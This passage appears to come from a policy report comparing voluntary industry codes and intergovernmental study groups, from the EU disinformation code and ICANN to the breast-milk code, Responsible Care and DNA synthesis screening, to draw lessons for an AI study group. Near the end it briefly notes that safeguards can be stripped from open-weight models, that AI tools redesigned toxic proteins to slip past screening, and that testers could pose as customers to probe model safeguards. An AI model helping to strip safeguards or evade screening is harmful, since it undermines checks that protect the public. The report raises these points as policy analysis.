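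Facebook, Google and Twitter opened public archives of political adverts in the EU before the European elections of May 2019. This was a level 3 change, though they had already opened similar archives in the United States. Most of the code's other results were at level 2. Companies reported their own figures, often without separating them by country, so national regulators had trouble checking them.

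A stronger version of the code followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories and 44 commitments, but each company could choose which commitments to accept. Twitter left in May 2023. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos and would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments.

By then the EU was attaching both codes to the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission can fine companies that break the law up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The hate-speech code came under the Act in January 2025 and the disinformation code that July.

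Joining a code remains voluntary, and leaving one doesn't automatically break the law. But independent auditors must now check whether a large platform keeps the commitments it has signed, and the Commission can treat participation as evidence that the platform is reducing risks. A company that leaves, as Twitter (now X) did with the disinformation code, still has to show how it deals with those risks.

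The prospect of audits probably gave companies a reason to drop commitments they disliked before the change took effect. The revised hate-speech code also set one target below what companies had already achieved. They now aim to review at least two-thirds of the reports from monitoring organisations within 24 hours, but they had reviewed more than 80% in that time in every test from 2018 to 2021. A study group that wants members to turn its code into law should expect companies to drop commitments in the same way before that happens.

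### The United Nations and ICANN

ICANN, a non-profit organisation founded in California in 1998, coordinates internet names. Its work includes managing the root, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .br. Until 2016, it did this under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve changes to the list. Other governments disliked depending on the United States, but at a UN summit in 2003 they could not agree on an alternative.

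The UN secretary-general then appointed the Working Group on Internet Governance, with forty members from governments, companies and civil society. It could only give advice. In mid-2005 it offered four options for overseeing ICANN, three of which would have created new international bodies with a large role for governments.

Two weeks before the group published its report, the Commerce Department announced that the United States would keep its role in approving changes to the root. In September the EU proposed replacing American control with joint control by governments. According to Crooked Timber's *Third time lucky for EU and internet governance* (2014), this proposal failed, as had an EU suggestion in the late 1990s that the UN should get involved.

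American officials lobbied hard against the EU plan. Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, and the commerce secretary wrote to the foreign secretary of Britain, which held the EU presidency, to ask the EU to reconsider. The House of Representatives voted 423 to 0 for keeping American control. At the second UN summit, in Tunis that November, governments left ICANN and its contract unchanged. They also created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to governments, companies and campaigners. The forum has no power to oversee ICANN or make binding decisions. Google and Microsoft attend it, which is level 1.

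ICANN later made one change that governments had requested at Tunis. In 2009 it began accepting applications for country domains in scripts such as Arabic, Chinese and Cyrillic, and the first went live in 2010. But engineers had started working on this before the summit, and China had already introduced Chinese-character domains inside its own networks. ICANN had good reason to worry that other countries would do the same and split the internet's naming system. China's ability to create domains without ICANN may well have had more influence than the UN text.

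The United States gave up its contract with ICANN in October 2016, eleven years after Tunis. It had said in 1998 that it intended to do so eventually. The immediate pressure came after Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of US surveillance in June 2013. ICANN's leaders then called for a faster move away from US control, and Brazil announced a conference on the subject.

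The forum had kept the question open and given officials and engineers a place to discuss it, which perhaps made the transfer easier. But the United States set the terms, refusing any plan that would give its role to a government or intergovernmental body, as three of the Working Group's options would have done. ICANN is still a Californian organisation under American law.

### How do the cases compare?

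A legal threat counts as credible here if a law already allowed someone to punish the company for refusing, or if governments were clearly preparing such a law. The levels show how far each change reached, even where the group was only one of several causes.

| Case | What changed | Level | Credible legal threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Passport, 2003 | More control over personal details; extra information for EU residents | 4; 3 for the information | Yes, from national authorities in Europe and the FTC |
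| Google's search logs, 2007–08 | Shorter retention worldwide | 4 | Yes, though Google disputed how far European law applied |
| Google's privacy policy, 2012–15 | Nothing significant at the group's request; a clearer policy after national enforcement | None, then at least 3 | Yes, but with small fines |
| Christchurch Call, from 2019 | Stricter livestreaming rules; an independent GIFCT | 4 for livestreaming | Yes, from Australian law and a draft EU law |
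| EU hate-speech code, from 2016 | Faster reviews and more removals, until 2020 | Mostly 3 | Yes, from German law and possible EU law |
| EU disinformation code, from 2018 | Company reports; archives of political adverts | 2 and 3 | Weak at first; stronger once the EU drafted the Digital Services Act |
| UN Working Group and forum, from 2004 | Companies attend; ICANN's oversight stayed the same until the US changed it | 1 | No |

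## What did voluntary codes achieve in other industries?

Voluntary codes have achieved the most where governments turned them into law or companies had their own reasons to change. Many companies signed up and then did little. In the chemical industry, which researchers have studied most closely, members of a voluntary programme cut their pollution more slowly than companies outside it.

### What can study alone do?

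Three intergovernmental study groups, one for copper, one for nickel, and one for lead and zinc, follow their metals' markets from a shared base in Lisbon. Like the BRICS AI Study Group, they exist mainly to exchange information.

The copper group's founding terms appear in *Mandat för Internationella kopparstudiegruppen (ICSG)* (2009), published by Utrikesdepartementet, the Swedish foreign ministry. The group may collect statistics, assess the market every year and commission studies. It may not trade in copper, and its studies can make only general recommendations, which leave each member free to run its own copper industry. It must try to keep companies' information confidential. Its members pay for a permanent secretariat and undertake to supply data as best they can. The BRICS group has no permanent secretariat and no such undertaking from its members, as far as its published documents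 show.

The International Nickel Study Group publishes a monthly bulletin on production, use, trade and stocks, and gives its members a market forecast twice a year. Its 2024 directory covered 197 mines and 245 smelters and refineries, according to its *Statistics Committee Work Program 2024-2025* (2024). Staff check each year how accurate their forecasts were, and any AI group that makes predictions should do the same.

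The nickel group has trouble getting data from governments. Its staff noted that members had recently been supplying less data, and some of the most important countries don't belong. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of members includes neither Indonesia nor China, which used almost 56% of the world's nickel in 2021. Staff contact companies in non-member countries directly, and the group paid a Chinese consultancy to report on China's market. An AI group without the United States as a member could study American developers in much the same way.

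It's less clear that companies act on the figures. The International Nickel Study Group's *Statistical Activities* describes the bulletin as the recognised basis for most of companies' nickel analysis, but the group isn't a neutral judge of its own bulletin. Analysts do read such data. In November 2025, a bank advised caution about further sharp rises in copper prices until the copper group's figures confirmed a shortage, according to FXStreet's *Copper market still well supplied according to ICSG in September* (2025). No independent study appears to show that a company opened, closed or redesigned a mine because of a study group's statistics.

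The lead and zinc group once did much more than compile statistics. Governments had given it the task of considering solutions to trade problems, as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group's *The Study Group* explains. In March 1961 its members concluded that there was too much lead on the market and decided to hold supply about 2% below expected consumption. Australia, Mexico, Peru, Sweden, the United States and the European Economic Community announced production cuts, according to *International Lead and Zinc Study Group* (1961), a journal's summary of the meeting.

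The US government gave foreign producers a reason to take part. According to the United States Tariff Commission's *Lead and Zinc* (1962), it offered to trade American farm products for their surplus lead if they limited production, and arranged to take 105,000 short tons from producers in Canada and Australia. The American lead price still fell, from an average of 11.9 cents a pound in 1960 to 9.5 cents in February 1962, its lowest since 1946. It might have fallen further without the production cuts.

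This is good evidence that a study group can help coordinate production, but the companies had an unusual incentive. A company that cut its lead output could hope for a higher price on the lead it still sold. Halden AI, the invented Seattle company, would get no such reward for delaying a model, and many of its customers could move to a competitor within days.

Lead is also much easier to measure than AI safety. A tonne of refined lead is nearly the same whoever produces it, so statisticians can add up the output of different companies. Joint exercises by government institutes showed that safety scores depend on the test.

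AI developers that are nervous about discussing safety with their rivals might find it easier with governments present, as in the metals study groups. Companies advise the copper group through an industry panel, as the International Copper Study Group's *The Study Group* describes. The group's *Study Group Membership* adds that companies can work together there on data and regulation "free of antitrust constraints". This is the group's own description, and a study group can't exempt anyone from competition law.

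### Did the breast-milk code change how companies sell formula?

In the 1970s campaigners accused Nestlé and other companies of persuading mothers in poor countries to replace breast milk with formula. Parents often mixed the powder with unsafe water, or used too little of it to save money, and babies fell ill. In May 1981 the World Health Organization's member states adopted an international marketing code by 118 votes to one, with the United States voting against.

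Under the code, companies should not advertise formula to the public, give mothers free samples or promote it through gifts to health workers. WHO's members adopted the code as a non-binding recommendation, but they asked companies directly to follow it whatever national law required. The BRICS leaders' statement on AI contains no such request.

American campaigners began the boycott in 1977, before the code was adopted. Nestlé didn't sell infant formula in the United States at the time, so supporters stopped buying its coffee and chocolate instead. Campaigners called off the boycott in 1984, after Nestlé agreed to apply the code in developing countries, but resumed it in 1988 because companies were still giving hospitals free formula. The boycott probably put most of the pressure on Nestlé, while the code gave campaigners specific demands that most of the world's governments had endorsed.

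**National laws** followed slowly. By March 2024, 146 of WHO's 194 member states had put at least some of the code into law, according to Dairy Business MEA's *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations* (2024). WHO scores each country's law out of 100, as WHO Western Pacific's *Breastfeeding for a sustainable start in life* (2026) explains, and counts a voluntary agreement with companies as no legal measure at all:

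| How closely the law follows the code | Score | Countries, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially | 75–100 | 33 |
| Moderately | 50 to under 75 | 40 |
| Some provisions | Under 50 | 73 |
| No legal measures | None | 48 |

After 43 years, about one country in six had a law close to the code. The Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Global Breastfeeding Scorecard, 2025* (2025) gives the same share, 17%.

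Two older surveys give conflicting evidence on how much a law adds. In interviews across four cities, published in the *BMJ*, Taylor (1998) found that 97 of 370 mothers in Bangkok had received free samples of formula, bottles or teats, compared with one of 385 in Dhaka. Bangladesh had a law and Thailand a voluntary code, but companies also had less to gain from marketing in Dhaka, which was much poorer. Five years later, Aguayo and colleagues found similar levels of violations in Burkina Faso, which had a law, and neighbouring Togo, which didn't. They concluded that a law needs to be supported by monitoring and trained health workers.

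The World Health Organization's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026) reports an association between stronger laws and higher breastfeeding rates. This doesn't establish cause, because governments that pass strict laws may also do more to help mothers breastfeed. South Africa has had strict marketing rules since 2012, yet only 22% of its infants under six months were exclusively breastfed, less than half the global rate. Almost half of the health professionals surveyed there reported direct contact with formula companies, according to Daily Maverick's *How healthcare workers can promote breastfeeding and protect families* (2026).

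Monitoring suggests that companies comply only partly with the code. In 2021 the Access to Nutrition Initiative, which rates food companies, judged Danone's marketing to be 68% in line with the code and Nestlé's 57%. TRT World's *Baby formula milk makers still using 'unethical' marketing techniques* reports that three leading companies in China (Feihe, Mengniu and Yili) scored zero. Campaigners have watched the big European companies for decades, which may explain much of the gap. In 2022 Nestlé said it would stop promoting formula for babies under six months worldwide. This would be a level 4 change, but it came four decades after the code.

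WHO and UNICEF surveyed 8,500 parents in eight countries and found that more than half had seen or received formula marketing, rising to 84% in the UK and 97% in China. Much of this marketing broke the code, according to TRT World, though some would have been legal under national law. Formula sales have more than doubled since 1981, but incomes and the number of mothers in paid work have also risen, so the sales figures alone can't show that the code failed.

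Companies and their home governments still resist stricter rules. In 2018 The New York Times reported that American officials had threatened Ecuador with trade measures to stop it from proposing a breastfeeding resolution at WHO. Ecuador backed down, but Russia, which had less to lose, proposed the resolution instead, and most of it passed. A study group that expects American pressure could likewise have the member least exposed to it introduce its proposals.

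The UK competition regulator made 11 recommendations on infant formula in February 2025. The health ministry met manufacturers at least seven times and a coalition of breastfeeding groups twice before the government rejected two of the recommendations and deferred three, according to Nutrition Insight's *UK officials met infant formula industry seven times as CMA reforms stalled*. Leading brands held or cut their prices while ministers were deciding and raised them after the decision. The timing could be a coincidence, but it fits the pattern of companies behaving better while regulation is a threat.

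The infant formula code is encouraging for an AI study group in one respect, because a few multinationals dominate both markets. But violations of the formula code are far easier to see than those of an AI code would be. A mother can photograph a free sample, whereas nobody outside Halden can see whether it skipped a test during training. Shoppers can also easily give up a brand of coffee, while a bank that has built its customer service around one model may need months to switch.

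The code's drafters also had the advantage of a product that changes slowly. Even so, marketing technology changed faster than the rules, and fewer than 20% of countries explicitly ban formula promotion on digital platforms, according to the Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Regulating Digital Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes*.

### Why did the UN give up on a code for all multinationals?

A much broader UN code failed. Governments became interested in such a code after the press revealed in 1972 that the American company ITT had tried to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. The UN set up a commission and a research centre on transnational corporations, and governments began drafting the code in 1977.

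Governments agreed on many passages of the code but not on the most contentious ones. Developing countries mostly wanted rules for companies, while rich countries also wanted rules on how governments treated companies, including compensation when a government nationalised their property. Governments also disagreed about whether the code should be binding and whether it should cover the Soviet bloc's state-owned enterprises. Rich countries had less need to compromise because they had already agreed their own voluntary guidelines at the OECD in 1976.

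Meanwhile, many developing countries fell into debt and began to compete for the foreign investment they had wanted to control. The United States, home to many of the companies, came to see the project as outdated and lobbied against it. Talks in July 1992 ended without agreement, and governments abandoned the draft.

The breast-milk code had taken less than two years to negotiate. It covered one type of product and a short list of marketing practices, and governments could point to sick babies as evidence of harm. The broader code covered companies in every industry and reopened an old argument about property rights. An AI study group is therefore more likely to agree on something like incident reports than on a general code for technology companies.

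AI has only a dozen or so frontier developers, so a narrow text would be easier to write than it was in the 1970s. But a fifteen-year negotiation would be useless, because the models it covered would be gone long before it ended. Governments still compete for investment as they did then, and those that might want to regulate an AI company also hope it will build a data centre.

### Did Responsible Care reduce pollution?

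Responsible Care is the chemical industry's programme for improving safety and environmental performance. Canadian producers launched it in 1985, soon after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988, and chemical associations in more than 60 countries have since adopted it. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. At first they assessed their own progress, and the American association expelled nobody for falling short.

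King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether American members improved faster than non-members between 1987 and 1996. They used a federal inventory in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals, and gave more weight to more harmful chemicals. They estimated how much a factory of a given size and industry would normally release, then measured how far each company was above or below that level.

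The companies that joined already polluted more than comparable companies. The whole industry became cleaner over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that programmes without penalties attract companies that want a good reputation without doing the work to earn it.

Their comparison can't fully separate the effect of joining from the type of company that joins. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to address this by using the characteristics of other firms in the same industry to predict who would join. They estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than they would have outside the programme.

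In a second study, however, the same researchers found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. The two results are compatible because managers have more reason to prevent accidents than pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own factory and makes the news, while the harm from slow pollution falls mostly on the neighbours. By analogy, an AI code might do more to prevent a data leak that embarrasses the company than a harm that falls on people outside it.

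The American association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s. The effect is hard to isolate because regulation and the industry were also changing, and the evidence on pollution remains unsettled. Better evidence that audits can help comes from elsewhere. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found that American factories certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, reduced their pollution more than similar uncertified factories.

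How auditors are chosen and paid can greatly affect how honestly they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits. Some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For the other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited then cut pollution. The result supports Anthropic's suggestion of assigning AI assessors at random. However, the Gujarat factories faced a regulator that could punish them, and companies under a purely voluntary code would not.

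Researchers could measure Responsible Care's effect only because American law required members and non-members to report the same kinds of figures. AI has no comparable public inventory, so a code for developers could fail in the same way and no one could show it. King and Lenox also had ten years of data on factories that changed gradually. A frontier developer would replace its models many times in ten years, so early findings might be of little use in judging its latest model.

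### How far did DNA screening spread?

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply someone with part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a journalist at The Guardian showed the risk by buying a short piece of smallpox DNA by post.

Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. Members compare each gene order with a database of dangerous sequences. They also check who the customer is and look more closely at any order that raises concerns. American, European and Chinese companies have joined, and the consortium has said that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

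The protocol spread across borders without a treaty because the leading suppliers were few and had similar interests. A bioterrorist attack using one company's DNA could have led to strict regulation of all of them. The US government also published screening guidance in 2010, so companies largely knew what officials expected.

Many smaller suppliers did not join. Screening software flags harmless orders as well as dangerous ones, and a specialist has to examine each flagged order, so a supplier that doesn't screen can be faster and cheaper. High participation is also less reassuring here than in most industries, because a dangerous customer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

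Even companies that screen orders can miss dangerous ones. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to flag their genes. Software makers fixed most of the weakness before the team published.

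Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers that, from 2025, they must buy only from suppliers that screened. This would have reached foreign suppliers through their American customers without regulating those suppliers directly. In May 2025 the Trump administration ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The UK issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. No major supplier country appears to have had a general screening law in force at that point.

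DNA synthesis is probably the closest of these cases to frontier AI, because in both industries a small number of companies in rival countries sell a useful product that a few customers could turn into a weapon. Customers in both can also switch suppliers easily, which puts careful companies at a disadvantage. But a DNA supplier can inspect each order before shipping it, whereas Alibaba has no such opportunity when someone downloads one of its open-weight models and removes the safeguards.

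The disguised orders suggest how a study group could compare a model's safeguards in different countries without the developer's cooperation. Its testers could buy subscriptions and pose as ordinary customers, though the company's terms of use might forbid the test.
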